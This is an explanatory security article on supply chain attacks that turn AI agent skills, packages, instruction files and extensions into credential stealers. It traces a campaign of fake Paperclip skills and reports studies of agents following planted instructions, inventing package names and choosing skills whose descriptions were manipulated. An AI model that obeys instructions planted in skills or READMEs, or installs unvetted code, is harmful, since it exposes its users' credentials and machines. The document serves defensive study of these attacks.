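# How supply chain attacks turn trusted AI artifacts into stolen credentials

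## What the artifacts are and the stages an attack passes through

A software supply chain attack reaches its victims through software they chose to install. The attacker tampers with a component that other people build on, or publishes a fake one under a familiar name, and the victims' machines download and run it. The method is older than AI agents. In 2020 Russian hackers put malicious code into updates of Orion, a network management program from the US company SolarWinds, and the breach affected about 18,000 organisations.

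AI agents now install some software themselves. An agent is an AI model that can use tools to do things like read files, run shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) and install software. An artifact is anything that an agent takes in from outside and uses. Many artifacts come from registries, which are public sites that offer them for download, such as npm and PyPI for code packages, ClawHub and skills.sh for skills, and Hugging Face for models. Attackers usually want credentials, which are secrets that grant access, such as passwords, tokens, SSH keys (which log a user in to remote machines), cloud keys and wallet keys. In late November 2026, the security company AIR described a campaign called TrojanPony, in which fake copies of popular coding skills stole developers' credentials and then infected other projects. The campaign reached 487 repositories on the code-hosting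 site GitHub, according to *AI Skills 暗藏木馬！駭客竊取憑證、487個GitHub儲存庫遭波及* (2026) in the Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報.

### How an agent works

A coding agent works on software projects, usually from a terminal or an editor. A personal agent handles tasks in its user's mail, calendar and files. In both, the model reads the text so far, chooses a next step and outputs a request to use a tool. A surrounding program, called the harness, carries out the request and adds the result to the text, and the cycle repeats. Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, gives the example of a user who asks an agent to fix failing tests. Without being told the steps, the agent runs the tests, reads the errors, searches for the relevant source files, edits them and runs the tests again.

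The agent's commands run with the permissions of the user who started it. Anthropic's documentation describes Claude Code's terminal access as "Any command you could run", and by default the operating system treats a command the model requested the same as one the user typed. A harness can limit this access by requiring approval for certain actions or blocking them, and an administrator can confine the agent to a container or a separate account. Without such limits, the agent can open any key file that the user can.

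The model's context window, the text it works from at a given moment, holds the user's request alongside file contents, command outputs, instruction files and loaded skills. If an attacker puts a sentence in a README (a project's introductory document) and the user downloads it, only the model's judgement and any filter the harness adds can keep the model from treating that sentence as a request.

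Snyk (2026), a security company, described how this goes wrong with OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent. A user asks the agent to check their Gmail. The agent proposes a Google skill, and when the user agrees, it downloads the skill from ClawHub and reads the instructions, which the attacker wrote. They call for an extra utility, so the agent gives the user the download link. The user, rather than the agent, then runs the installer, which is malware.

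### Six kinds of artifact

A package is a bundle of reusable code that a developer or agent fetches by name from a registry, using a program called a package manager. Its code runs when another program imports it. Sometimes it runs earlier, through an install hook, which is a command the package manager can run during installation. A package that other software needs is a dependency of that software, and dependencies have dependencies of their own. Huntress' *axios npm Compromise* puts these chains at up to five or six layers deep. Packages installed only because another package needs them are transitive dependencies, and nobody chose them by name. On 31 March 2026 attackers used this route against axios, a JavaScript library with about 100 million downloads a week. They took over its lead maintainer's npm account and published two new versions. NVISO's *The Axios npm supply chain incident*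 (2026) explains that the only change was one added dependency, whose install hook put a remote-control program on the machine installing it.

A skill is a folder of written instructions, sometimes with scripts, that tells an agent how to do a task. Users install skills from a registry with a single command or copy them from a repository. Skills usually run code through their main file, SKILL.md, which documents a command with blanks in it. The agent fills in the blanks, and the harness runs the result with the user's privileges. *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) examined all 48,682 skills on ClawHub in March 2026 and found executable code in 44.3%. The rest were pure text, but *The sorry state of skill distribution* (Trail of Bits, 2026) points out that a malicious skill can carry its harmful instructions in plain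 language. Some skills also include an installer script. Harnesses such as Claude Code do not run it automatically, but the agent reads SKILL.md each time it uses the skill and may issue an install command it finds there. Li and colleagues counted 6.6 to 22.8 times as many risky install instructions in SKILL.md files as in installers.

An instruction file is a text file that an agent reads as guidance, such as a shared prompt or a project's rules file (often named CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md). It usually arrives inside a repository, though users also download such files individually. The file cannot execute anything itself, so it leads to running code only when an agent carries out one of its steps. In October 2026, the company Forever Security documented an instruction file, found among a user's downloads, that was meant to lure OpenAI's coding agent Codex into installing a package with malicious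 code. *A backdoored extension and malicious instruction files in AI coding tools* (anoni.net community, 2026) describes the case.

An editor extension is an add-on for a code editor that users install from the editor's marketplace. Later updates can replace it without much notice. It runs as a program inside the editor, so a malicious version needs no further trick to run its code. For about 11 hours on 29 October 2026, the marketplace of the AI code editor Cursor carried a tampered copy of the Claude Code extension. The tampered copy added an SSH key that let the key's owner log in later, and it sent out details of the machine, according to The Hacker News' *Official Claude Code Extension on Cursor Marketplace Trojanized with Persistent SSH Backdoor* (2026).

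A repository is a project's folder of files and their history, which a user or agent clones, usually from GitHub. Its code runs when someone builds or tests the project. It can also run as soon as someone opens the project, through a workspace hook, which is a command in the project's settings that an editor or agent runs automatically. The ChainDrop worm of August 2026 planted such hooks in the settings of both Claude Code and the editor VS Code, according to OSV's *MAL-2026-11524*.

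A model file holds the numbers an AI model learned in training, and developers download it by name from a site such as Hugging Face. Some formats also store instructions for rebuilding program objects, so loading the file can run code. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) counts model files, packages and prompt templates as parts of an agent's supply chain.

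### The six stages

*Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (Bhardwaj, 2026) divides the life of a skill into authorship, publication, installation, execution and the persistence of state. The six stages below follow the attack rather than the artifact, because someone cleaning up afterward also has to trace the stolen credentials, which attackers may use to do damage on machines where nobody ever installed the artifact.

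| Stage | What happens | What a defender asks |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Trust gained | The attacker obtains a name, account, star count or clean scan that others rely on | Who published this, and what does the evidence for that prove? |
| 2. Artifact selected | A person, an agent or a package manager picks the artifact | What led to this choice, and who could have refused it? |
| 3. Code executed | A hook, an import or an agent's command starts the payload, the code that does the harm | Did the payload run here, when, and under which account? |
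| 4. Credentials collected | The payload reads key files, settings and login sessions | Which secrets could that account read at the time? |
| 5. Credentials sent out and used | The payload sends the data to a place the attacker controls (exfiltration), and the attacker logs in with it | Where did this machine connect, and who has used these credentials since? |
| 6. Persistence and spread | The attacker makes changes that outlast the artifact, and enters further accounts, machines or projects | What would remain after deleting the artifact, and what else could the credentials change? |

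Real attacks do not always go through every stage. Leaving an SSH key behind, as the tampered Cursor extension did, gives lasting access without stealing a password first. A worm repeats the stages. ChainDrop used npm identities stolen in the last stage on one machine to publish infected versions of more packages, which reached new victims who trusted those packages.

### One decision, all the rights

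Operating systems grant rights to users and the processes they start, not to the people who wrote the code. Once a process loads a package or follows a skill's instructions, that package or skill can do whatever the process can do. The user decides only whether to trust a name or a source, and an install command offers no way to withhold access to, for example, their SSH keys.

Bhardwaj describes the trust model of OpenClaw's marketplace as "install-and-run": publishing a skill requires no formal review, signature or statement of what the skill needs to access, and the skill then runs with the agent's full system privileges. Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, attributes the danger to the lack of a barrier between a skill's logic and the agent's authority, which lets a malicious skill use accounts the agent is already logged in to. Snyk says a skill inherits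 shell access, permission to read and write files, and the credentials in environment variables (settings that programs receive when they start). It contrasts this with traditional packages, which it says run in isolated contexts. But packages don't always run that way, since the axios dependency installed its remote-control program on ordinary developer workstations without any isolation.

The decision also rests on weak evidence, because developers often take a package's popularity as proof that someone has vetted it, as Huntress observes. AIR tested how easily an attacker can acquire that popularity (The Hacker News, 2026). The firm submitted a harmless skill to a repository with around 36,000 GitHub stars, and when the maintainers merged it, the skill took on the repository's star count. Scanners cleared the skill because it only pointed to a setup page, which was clean at the time. AIR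 later rewrote the page, so users who had trusted the skill at installation had in effect trusted whatever the page would later contain. Provenance checks, which establish what source and build an artifact came from, can improve the decision, but they do not reduce the artifact's permissions.

### What an agent changes, and what it leaves alone

Developers used to choose dependencies themselves. *Trust Me, Import This* (Liu, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) notes that coding agents now write the imports, recommend the packages and compose the install commands. They do this in seconds, in the middle of another task. According to *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* (2026), they also run the Python install command without inspecting what the package contains. Many human developers skip that inspection too, but a person who has to search for a package has a chance to notice an odd name.

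User review offers less protection than it appears to. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that bypasses the prompts. In a study with 1,053 paid testers, Anthropic replaced one prompt per session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers caught it, and the rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands, and since August 2026 Anthropic has been making it the default reviewer. The company was testing its own product, and the testers had none of their own projects at stake, so they may have been more careless than they would be at work. The 89% may also not hold for trojanised packages, because a command that installs one looks like any other install,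 and the study doesn't show how often the classifier would stop it.

An agent also acts on written instructions. It gives a skill "roughly the authority of a user prompt", according to The Hacker News, and it can mix text from elsewhere into its commands. Li and colleagues used a live agent to run 200 skills that their detectors had flagged as potentially vulnerable, and planted an attack in outside content that the agent had to process. The agent executed the planted payload in 48.5% of the skills, nearly always because its own shell ran the payload before the skill had started. That rate doesn't apply to skills in general, since the sample included only flagged ones, but the test shows that a skill written in good faith can still lead to the attacker's code running.

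Most other parts of the attack predate agents, including the registries, the install hooks and the key files in the home directory. A package that steals tokens works the same way whether a person or a model typed the command. Island's *AgentBaiting* (2026) traces about 7,600 malicious GitHub repositories to an operation that had targeted human developers for years before it began disguising repositories as skills. Agents are also not always worse than people at judging what is safe to install. When Island asked Claude Code to find a certain kind of skill, one run relayed a malicious repository's installation steps as a usable alternative, while other runs recognised the suspicious contents and refused to recommend it.

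### Downloads, users, executions and thefts

Reports of these attacks tend to confuse four quantities: how many times an artifact was downloaded, how many different people downloaded it, how many machines ran the attacker's code, and how much the attacker is proven to have stolen. These numbers can differ by many orders of magnitude.

npm counts a download each time it successfully delivers a package file. Its 2014 post *numeric precision matters* explains that the count includes downloads by build servers, mirrors and robots that fetch every package for analysis, and warns against reading it as a number of users. The count also omits installs from a local cache, which npm estimated in 2016 at about 66% of all installs. Island measured more than 14 million downloads from about 200 of the malicious repositories it found, but could not count downloads for thousands of others.

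Many large figures measure a package's overall popularity rather than downloads of the malicious version. CSA Singapore's *Ongoing npm Supply Chain Attack Affecting Keyv and Related Packages ("Shai-Hulud" Worm)* (2026), for example, connects ChainDrop with the packages' 2 billion monthly downloads. Axios gets 100 million downloads a week, but its malicious versions were available for under three hours, when all versions together would normally get fewer than 2 million. Huntress saw at least 135 machines contact the attacker's servers. This is a minimum, since it covers only what one company could observe, but it counts machines that ran the malicious code.

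The number of unique users affected is often unknowable. Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* reported more than 1.7 million installs on skills.sh for a family of malicious skills, but noted that this total was summed across skills, that the counters did not track unique users, and that the number of victims was unknown. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* still put "victims" next to the 1.7 million in its headline. Counting machines does not give the number of people either. NVISO saw its axios cases mainly on developer workstations and in Docker containers, and a build system can start many short-lived containers for one team.

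AIR says roughly 26,000 agents ran its test skill, which it could count because the script sent each user's email address to the firm. AIR was launching a skill marketplace at the time. The script took nothing else, so the test also shows that a skill's code can run without stealing credentials.

The widest gap between reach and theft dates from September 2025, when an attacker hijacked 18 npm packages with over 2 billion weekly downloads and used them to redirect cryptocurrency payments. That day, *all to steal a couple dollars* (TheJH, 2025) cited a Security Alliance estimate that the attacker had stolen about 5 cents in ether and another $20 or so. Parameter later put the total at $497. Investigators could add up the thefts because blockchain payments are public. Stolen credentials are harder to count, because copying an SSH key leaves the original in place, and its owner may learn of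 the theft only when someone uses the key, or never. A low count of confirmed thefts therefore doesn't show that an attack on credentials stole little. Zenity Labs bases its advice on whether the malicious code ran. If it did, they advise treating the agent and its machine as compromised. If someone merely installed the skill, they advise investigating, and replacing every credential within reach unless the investigation can rule out that the code ran.

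## One attack traced from start to finish: the fake Paperclip skills

Paperclip is an open-source program for managing a team of AI agents, and its developers publish skills that teach agents how to use it. In July 2026 an attacker copied the whole project, got the copied skills listed on skills.sh, and then added instructions that led agents to run a credential stealer. Zenity Labs noticed the campaign late on 1 August and reconstructed it from the attacker's public commits (saved changes to a repository). The attacker also imitated Browser Use, a tool that lets agents control a web browser.

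On 2 July the attacker registered a web domain resembling Paperclip's name and created a GitHub organisation, getpaperclipai, which is easy to confuse with the real paperclipai. The attacker uploaded a full copy of Paperclip's source code the same day. By 5 July skills.sh showed installs for the copied skills, which were still identical to the originals. The attacker altered the server code in the copy on 6 July, added a malicious setup document to the skills on 11 July, and added an install hook on 30 July. On 2 August Vercel, which runs skills.sh, and Microsoft, which owns GitHub, removed the listings and repositories within 12 hours of hearing from Zenity Labs.

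| Stage | What the attacker did | What the victim's agent saw | Check that could have exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Trust gained (from 2 July) | Copied Paperclip into a look-alike organisation and let clean skills collect installs | The real project's text and code under a slightly different owner name | Compare the owner with the repository that Paperclip's own website links to |
| 2. Artifact selected (from 5 July) | Had skills on the trending list by 11 July | A popular listing, and main skill files describing ordinary tasks | Compare the install count with the repository's age and stars |
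| 3. Code executed (from 6 July) | Put code or instructions that fetch the payload in the server code, the setup document and finally an install hook | A setup guide with the download as one of its normal steps | Read every file the skill refers to, and compare the copied source with the original |
| 4. Credentials collected | Programmed the payload to try 127 file locations on Unix or macOS | Ordinary setup output, because the payload read the files itself | Look for one process opening many unrelated key files |
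| 5. Credentials sent out and used | Received the files on a server and quickly tested some credentials | At most, a web address that looked like a routine health check | Block unknown destinations with an egress allowlist, or search network logs for them |
| 6. Persistence and spread | Left altered copies of the program and skills on victims' machines | The same files as before the takedown | Search machines and other repositories for the fake organisation's name |

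Zenity Labs describes no self-copying code in this campaign, so stage 6 mostly involved what the attack left behind. The Browser Use imitation followed a similar plan on a smaller scale. OSV's *MAL-2026-6947* (2026) covers fake Paperclip add-ons that a different account published on npm in the same period. Anyone searching logs for "paperclip" should keep those packages separate from this campaign.

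### Clean files earned the reputation

PyPI stores the packages it lists, but skills.sh mostly points to files kept elsewhere. Vercel's *Building a self-driving skills.sh leaderboard* explains that anyone can publish a skill in their own GitHub repository, and it appears on the site once people install it. The install count is tied to the repository and skill name, so the fake skills kept their counts and rankings when the attacker changed the files on 11 July. That day, the leading fake skill ranked eighth on the 24-hour trending list with 7,800 installs, and six of the fake skills together showed 46,600 installs.

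*Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill* (Hoppe, 2026) retraces AIR's test, in which only the linked web page changed. The Paperclip attacker instead changed files in the repository, which left a dated commit and a different hash (a short fingerprint computed from the files). A defender who had recorded the reviewed version could have noticed the change.

A user who pins a skill installs one exact commit, so later changes to the repository don't reach them. On 6 September, the skills.sh installer added support for pinning to a commit, according to Releasebot's *skills Updates & Release Notes* (2026), and since 16 November its lock file has also recorded the installed commit. A pin made on 8 July would have kept the clean skill files, but one made on 12 July would have kept the malicious ones, so pinning only helps if someone reviews the pinned version.

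The early install counts look odd too. On 5 July, three days after the repository appeared, one fake skill already had 2,264 installs. At the end of April, the genuine publisher's skills.sh listing, *paperclipai/paperclip*, had 312 installs across nine skills. The genuine total may have grown a lot by July, but it is hard to see how such a new copy got so many users. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) lists inflating download counts among the ways to rank a malicious skill above legitimate ones, and Vercel saw people trying to inflate their install counts within days of launching skills.sh. It is not known whether this attacker did so.

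A defender could also have compared the fake skill's installs with its GitHub stars. Claude Code Marketplaces, an independent directory, first recorded the skill on 14 July. Its page *Paperclip Create Plugin* showed 1,400 installs and one star for the fake, and about 23,000 installs and 8,100 stars for a genuine skill. A high star count proves little because people can buy or inherit stars, but a single star beside more than a thousand installs is a reason to check who owns the repository.

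### The harmful step was in a secondary document

An agent usually reads a skill's main file first and opens the others only when the task requires them. Nous Research's *Skills System* calls this pattern progressive disclosure and says it keeps unneeded text from taking up room in the agent's context window.

The attacker left the legitimate tasks in the main files and put the harmful step in setup-installation.md, which the agent was to open only when someone wanted to install or start Paperclip. There, the attacker presented the download as part of the setup. An agent that followed the guide would fetch encoded text from the attacker's server without checking the server's identity, decode the text into a program, run the program and delete it. The remaining steps copied the repository and started Paperclip, so the user got the working program they had asked for.

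A commit on 11 July placed identical copies of this file in seven locations. The attacker also made the skills for planning, for managing agents and for board members direct the agent to the main Paperclip skill, which directed it to the setup guide. Someone who reviewed only the planning skill's main file would have found no download command.

A reviewer therefore has to follow every reference, including references to other skills, and read the documents at the end of the chain. Searching the whole repository for commands that download and run something is quicker, and on 11 July it would have found the same file seven times. But a search limited to the skills would have missed the change to Paperclip's server code, which the attacker made five days earlier.

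### The copy as the "only supported" installation

An agent that needed Paperclip might have installed the genuine package from npm instead of the attacker's altered copy. To prevent this, the attacker warned agents against the npm package in the setup guide and wrote that a checkout (a local copy) of the fake repository was "the only supported way to install and run the project".

The agent read this claim in a skill that the user had chosen, and a skill from the project's developers would normally be right on this subject. The agent's context might have contained nothing to contradict it. However, Paperclip's genuine guide gives the npm package as the standard quick way to install. Even the fake organisation's profile page, which the attacker had copied from the original to getpaperclipai, still recommended the npm command on 4 July.

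Users can check a skill by finding the project's own website without using any link from the skill, then comparing the two sets of instructions. Automated audits can do this too. In April, three months before the campaign, Socket's *paperclip* (2026) flagged a different, unofficial Paperclip skill on skills.sh because its repository, command name and installer did not match those of the official publisher. Socket rated that skill suspicious rather than malicious. A mismatch alone can't show much more than that, because unofficial skills are common and most have honest authors. A skill that also warns users away from the official package deserves much more suspicion.

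The attacker used the registry's reputation in the same way. In another file in the fake skill, they called skills.sh the "source of truth" for skills and told agents not to convert skills.sh addresses into GitHub ones. On GitHub, an agent or its user could have seen how new the organisation was.

### Four triggers and 127 file locations

Zenity Labs found four ways for the attacker's code to start:

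- An agent followed the instructions in a skill. The Paperclip skills had it download the payload directly, and the Browser Use skill had it install a malicious Python package.
- A program imported one of the attacker's two Python packages, or someone ran the package's command.
- From 30 July, a package manager ran the new install hook while installing the copied Paperclip. The attacker had named the script as if it collected telemetry.
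- Someone used the copied Paperclip normally. The change of 6 July started the download whenever a user or agent listed, opened or created a "company", which is Paperclip's unit for organising agents. The download started early in the process, so it happened even if the request then failed.

These triggers overlapped, so a log showing that an agent refused to run the download command in the setup guide doesn't prove that the machine is safe. If the agent carried on with the rest of the guide, it would still have installed the altered program, and the payload would have started the first time someone opened a company. The same would have happened to a user who reviewed the skills on 7 July, found them clean, and ran Paperclip from the fake repository.

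The payload's absence from the disk doesn't rule out an infection either, because the code in the server deleted the downloaded file after a minute. The code also gave no error if something went wrong, but it left a small marker file so that it would run only once in each folder. Ordinary TypeScript projects create files with the same name, so Zenity Labs advises treating the marker as evidence only alongside signs that the payload ran or contacted the attacker's server.

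The server delivered a credential stealer of about 10 kilobytes. On Unix or macOS it tried 127 file locations, 71 in the user's home directory and 56 in the current project. On Windows it tried 108. In the home directory, it looked for SSH keys, cloud and Kubernetes credentials, saved Git logins, package registry tokens, database passwords and shell settings. In the project, it looked for environment files, deployment settings, service account keys and files with obvious names such as secrets.json. It skipped the contents of files over 5 MiB.

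The program looked in 127 places, and most machines would have had files in only some of them. It also sent back a list of the locations where it had found nothing, so the attacker could see which tools the victim did not use. According to OSV's *MAL-2026-10484* (2026), the Python version also copied every environment variable of the running process, so moving keys from files into environment variables would not have protected them.

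### Two hours on PyPI, three weeks on skills.sh

The attacker published the first Python package, browser-use-headless, on PyPI on 13 July. Defenders identified it in under two hours. Amazon's scanning service Inspector and a researcher, Kamil Mańkowski, both reported it, with timestamps nine minutes apart in the OSV record. A second package, paperclip-ai, followed on 20 July. This time the attacker published harmless source code but had an automated build upload a different, hand-made file through trusted publishing. Mańkowski reported that package within the hour. The malicious skills stayed up from 11 July to 2 August and were trending for much of that time.

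The difference is partly due to where the harmful code was. Each Python package contained the stealer, in a fixed release that scanners could download and examine. The skills contained a few lines of instructions and a web address, while the stealer was on the attacker's server. Zenity (2026) argues that tools that only read a skill will miss such attacks. Its own service, AI Total, has a live agent run the skill in a closed environment stocked with fake credentials and records what happens.

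This case only partly supports Zenity's argument, and Zenity sells agent security, as The Next Web's *Malicious AI ‘skills’ turned agents into credential thieves, at scale* points out. Running a skill does reveal things that reading it can't, such as what the server delivers that day. But a person reading this setup guide could have spotted the instructions to download something, decode it and run it, which were in readable text. The method was familiar by then. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026) studied 157 confirmed malicious skills and found that remote script execution was the most frequent technique, at 25.2% of all instances recorded.

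Vercel had also described a review process that should have caught it. In February, the company wrote that Claude reviewed every skill anyone installed, read every text file in the skill's folder and repeated the review whenever the folder's hash changed. Vercel's listed warning signs included encoded text that gets decoded and run, and unexplained commands that download and run a script. At least some of the seven copies of the setup guide were inside skill folders, and installs continued after 11 July, so a new review should have started that day. It is unclear whether that review took place or what the result was.

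The rule for removing skills may be a weakness. According to the skills.sh "About" page, partner companies audit skills, and the directory excludes those that fail every audit. A single mistaken pass therefore keeps a skill listed. The rule makes sense if false alarms are common, since many honest skills download things. But users have to check the individual audit results, because a listing reveals little about them.

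The Python packages were the clearest missed opportunity to find the campaign early. The public record for browser-use-headless, dated 13 July, listed the server that received the stolen data. By then, the setup guide on skills.sh had been sending agents to the same server for two days. Anyone who searched the listed skills for that address could have found the campaign almost three weeks sooner. A week after that record, the one for the second package, reproduced in Hacktron's *paperclip-ai @0.1.1* (2026), linked it to the same campaign, and the package's name referred to Paperclip. When a malicious package becomes public, companies can search their own machines for its addresses, checking installed skills and instruction files as well as package lists.

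Users who did notice something could easily have reported it to the attacker. skills.sh's *Frequently Asked Questions* advises anyone with a problem to open an issue in the skill's own repository, which in this case belonged to the attacker. Users can report malicious skills through Vercel's security disclosure process, but they would have to find it on skills.sh's *Contact* page.

Despite PyPI's quick detection, downloads of both packages continued until 26 July, 13 days after the first report and six days after the second. Some of these downloads may have come from mirrors or researchers. An early report protects only people whose tools act on it or who wait before installing new versions (a cooldown).

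### What 1.7 million installs can show

The 1.7 million installs that Zenity Labs reported are a sum over several skills, and the individual counts suggest how much that sum exaggerates the attack's reach. On 11 July the leading skill had 7,800 installs and all six together had 46,600, so their counts were nearly equal. Later, several skills each showed close to 300,000 installs, and six times that is roughly 1.7 million.

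Such even counts would be surprising if people had picked skills one at a time. On the genuine listing in April, installs ranged from nine to 81 per skill. The most likely explanation is that most people installed the whole set at once, which added one to each counter. The total would then represent roughly 300,000 installs of the set. A script that repeatedly installed the whole set would produce the same pattern.

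The 300,000 installs don't mean 300,000 people either. skills.sh's *Privacy* page explains that the installer reports the skill, the agent, a rough time and a fingerprint based partly on the internet address. The site uses the fingerprint to remove duplicates within an hour, then discards it. A build server that sets up a fresh machine every few hours could therefore add to the count all day. The count can also be too low, because users can switch reporting off. According to OpenClaw's *Telemetry*, ClawHub reports installs only from logged-in users, which at least gives it a way to tell users apart.

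Many installs would also never have led to the payload. Installs before 11 July delivered clean skill files. After that date, the agent still had to open the setup guide and follow it, and it had no reason to open the guide if Paperclip was already running. Someone who had the skill but never set up Paperclip from the fake repository may have lost nothing.

Zenity's marketing shows how easily such figures can be overstated. Its press release describes another malicious skill, apparently unrelated to the Paperclip campaign, with more than 250,000 installs. A heading on Zenity's *AI Total* product page gives the same figure as "250,000 Machines".

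An actual count of victims would require data from the attacker's server, or many companies searching their network logs for connections to it. No public figure has come from either source. According to the OSV record, someone quickly tested credentials stolen through the Python package, which suggests the attacker was monitoring what arrived. Those credentials may have been bait planted by a researcher.

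## How an agent comes to choose a malicious artifact

The fake Paperclip skills relied on a trending list and a familiar name. But often the user doesn't name a package. For example, someone asks an agent to build a bot that trades tokens on the Solana blockchain, and the agent has to find the packages itself. It may recall a suitable one from its training data. Otherwise it searches a registry or the web, reads the names and descriptions in the results, and compares them with the task. Then it adds its choice to the project's manifest, the file that lists the packages the project needs, and the package manager downloads that package along with all its dependencies.

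An attacker can interfere with each step:

| Step | What the agent relies on | What an attacker can do |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | Names the model learned or guesses | Register a name that models tend to invent |
| Search | The registry's ranking | Add text that raises an artifact's rank |
| Reading descriptions | The publisher's own words | Claim to be the best or most trusted option |
| Matching to the task | The request, plus any skills already loaded | Offer exactly the missing function, or supply a skill that changes how the agent compares options |
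| Adding | The project's documents and the package manager | Point to a different registry, or hide the payload in a transitive dependency |

### Names that models invent

A model sometimes produces a plausible name for a package that does not exist. Installing it normally fails, but if an attacker has registered the name, the installation delivers the attacker's code. Registering such names for this purpose is known as slopsquatting. In 2023 the security researcher Bar Lanyado noticed that models were recommending a nonexistent package called huggingface-cli. Lanyado uploaded an empty package under that name, and it had more than 30,000 downloads in three months.

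The first large measurement covered 16 models from 2023 and 2024. On average, 5.2% of the packages that commercial models mentioned did not exist, compared with 21.7% for open-source models. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) tested five models released between October 2025 and March 2026 on the same prompts, and checked the package names against the live registries in November. The rates ranged from 3.6% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 5.0% for GPT-5.4-mini. The one open-weight model, DeepSeek V3.2, did about as well as the commercial ones. Companies have released stronger models since. The tested models also could not search, and searching would prevent many of these errors.

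All five models had 104 invented names in common, so an attacker could reach users of several companies' models by registering just one of them. Few attackers seem to be doing this so far. People registered 25 of 2,282 invented names within about six months, and one of those packages contained malware. Churilov did not inspect the code of most of the others, and it is unclear whether the malware's author chose the name because models invent it. The models also suggested at least 23 names whose packages had contained malware before the registries removed it.

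Checking that a package exists would miss some of the danger. *Names Can Hurt* (2026) found that half of the package names invented by small models running on a user's own computer already existed on PyPI, as low-quality packages or lookalikes.

Agents also invent addresses. A GitHub address includes the owner's name, but users tend to leave it out and say "clone librepods", so the agent has to supply it. Spira, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Beware of Agentic Botnets*, asked six models for the addresses of well-known projects from before 2019 and trending projects from 2025. Without search, the models got the owner wrong in 0.9% of answers about the old projects and 92% of answers about the recent ones. In 27% of the answers about recent projects, the owner's name the model gave was free for anyone to register.

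Agents avoid most wrong addresses when they search the web first. In tests with Cursor's command-line agent, 93% of addresses were correct when the agent had searched, compared with 1% when it had not. It skipped the search in about a third of cases. Whether it searched depended on the model and the phrasing of the request. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never searched when the user simply told it to clone a project.

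The team then registered one of the invented owner names and planted instructions in a repository under that name. Depending on the coding assistant and model, the agent fetched the repository and carried out the instructions in 20% to 65% of trials. In a similar test with skills, OpenClaw and two related agents did so in 40% to 100% of trials, though each combination had only ten trials. Users can avoid the problem by giving the agent a full address copied from the project's own website. The models often used the project's name as the owner's name, so an address of that form for a new project is worth checking.

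### Descriptions written to be chosen

When an agent does search, an attacker wants their skill to appear near the top of the results. Many registries rank skills partly by embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text, so texts on similar subjects get similar numbers. In *Under the Hood of SKILL.md*, Saha, Faghih and Feizi (2026) took 100 real skills from ClawHub and added about 20 words or word fragments to each, chosen to bring the skill's embedding closer to a search term. With an OpenAI embedding model, the altered skill outscored the original in 86% of cases. It reached the top ten in 80%, but it was ranked against only 20 other skills, so a randomly ranked skill would get there about half the time.

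ClawHub also takes downloads into account. Under a formula modelled on ClawHub's, altered skills with an average number of downloads still beat the baseline in 74% of cases. The added text was often a string of barely related words at the end of the file, and a person reading the whole skill could notice it.

The same May 2026 study also tested how agents choose from a list of results. Each agent saw two skills that did the same thing, the original and a copy with one extra sentence in its description. The researchers tried four kinds of sentence: claims to be the best, orders to choose the skill, claims of recent maintenance, and claims of security, such as "This skill is trusted by all agents." They tested each kind with five realistic requests for each of the 100 skills, which made 2,000 trials per model. The models were GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-5, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3-235B. On average, the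 agents chose the altered copy in 77.6% of trials, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Claims to be the best and direct orders were the most effective.

The effect may be smaller in practice, because the two skills were otherwise equivalent, whereas real search results differ in what they can do. In Saha and colleagues' examples, the altered copy also has "-pro" added to its name, which might account for some of the preference. They did not test people, who also respond to advertising. Adding the sentences takes an attacker little effort, but a team can remove their influence by having the agent compare skills on facts that the publisher does not write, such as the age of the account.

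An attacker can also influence an agent's choice through the skills the agent loads. *A Finger on the Scale* (2026) examines skills that change the criteria an agent uses to compare all its options, while the user's request, the list of candidates and their descriptions stay the same. Someone checking why an agent picked an odd package should therefore also look at which skills it had loaded when it chose.

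### Good with names, poor with sources

Many projects list their dependencies in a README or a manifest, and an agent setting up such a project mostly follows those files. *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* tested nine combinations of harness and model against twelve kinds of trap planted in such files. The agents caught almost all obvious misspellings but were less reliable with plausible variants, such as azurecore for azure-core. Cursor with automatic model selection installed such variants in 28 of 30 runs, while Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code installed none.

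Most agents paid much less attention to where a package came from. When the README told them to use an unfamiliar outside registry, six of the nine combinations of model and harness did so in every run. The harness mattered as much as the model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused that registry in all ten runs under GitHub's Copilot CLI and in none under Claude Code, but Claude Code did better on some other traps. A team therefore can't rely on a model's reputation for caution and has to test the combination it uses.

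### PromptMink: harmless bait and a replaceable payload

In the PromptMink campaign, an agent could install malicious code without choosing the package that contained it. *Claude adds malware to crypto agent* (Pezo, 2026) describes the campaign for the security company ReversingLabs, which attributes it to Famous Chollima, a North Korean hacking group. The attackers published bait packages on npm that offered functions for cryptocurrency developers. These packages contained no malicious code themselves, so anyone who inspected only their code would have found nothing wrong. But each had many dependencies, most of them popular packages such as axios, and among them was a payload package that stole files.

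This arrangement also made the campaign hard to stop. The first payload package, @hash-validator/v2, appeared in September 2025, and a bait package called @solana-launchpad/sdk soon depended on it. npm removed the payload package on 7 October. The attackers published identical code as @validate-sdk/v2 that same day, then updated the bait to use it. In November, they switched another bait package to @validate-sdk/v2 on the day the security company JFrog published a report on part of the campaign. The bait packages stayed available and kept the reputation they had built. ReversingLabs counted 60 packages and more than 300 versions over seven months.

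The first payload searched the current folder and its subfolders for environment files and JSON files, where developers often keep keys. Later versions searched home directories or whole drives and also looked for files with crypto-related names, which could give the attackers access to wallets. From March 2026, the payload compressed entire projects and sent out their source code. Some versions also left an SSH key for later access.

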